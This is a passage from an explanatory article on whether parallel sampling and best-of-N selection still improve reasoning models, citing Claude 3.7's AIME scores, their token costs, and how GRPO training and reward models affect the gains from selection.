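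The Claude 3.7 results suggest that it still does. R&D World gives two scores for the model on AIME 2024, a high school mathematics competition: 61.3% and 80.0%. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* identifies 80.0% as the score with parallel sampling, and the lower figure is presumably for a single attempt with extended thinking. The difference is between five and six of the competition's 30 problems. A fresh attempt can help because a model that has made an early mistake may keep building on it.

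Parallel attempts can also use extra compute when a single attempt sometimes can't. Anthropic notes that Claude generally stopped before its reasoning budget ran out, so a larger budget would often have made no difference. Separate attempts can run at the same time, so they add less delay than making one attempt many times longer.

The extra accuracy was expensive. At 64,000 tokens each, 256 attempts could use up to 16.4 million tokens on one question, or about $246 at the $15 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for its Sonnet models. The true cost would be lower because most attempts stopped early. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the gain a smaller N would have achieved. If each doubling of N added less than the one before, as is usual, the first few samples probably gave much of the benefit.

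The SWE-bench results for Claude 4 are weaker evidence on this point because Anthropic ran that benchmark without extended thinking. They show that selection can improve a model that edits files and runs commands over many steps, but not that it helps when the model also uses extended thinking.

Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards has moved part of the selection into training. GRPO, which DeepSeek used for its reasoning models, can check each group of answers automatically and make the better ones more probable. Sriraman and Block point out that training long-reasoning models this way depends on parallel sampling. After such training, the model is more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, so choosing among several answers helps less on similar problems.

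Schweisthal and colleagues found that selection with the Skywork reward model improved GSM8K results far more for Gemma 2 than for the newer Qwen3.5, which is consistent with this explanation. But the models differ in many ways besides their training, and school math problems leave a strong model little room to improve. Strong models may still benefit from many attempts on harder problems, such as those on AIME.

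Liu, Shi and Sun describe checkable rewards as a complement to RLHF because these rewards don't directly measure helpfulness, safety, tone or style. A reasoning model may write two correct explanations, one clear and one confusing, and a preference reward model could help choose between them. The benchmark results for Claude don't test this use, since a correct answer gets full marks however badly the model explains it.
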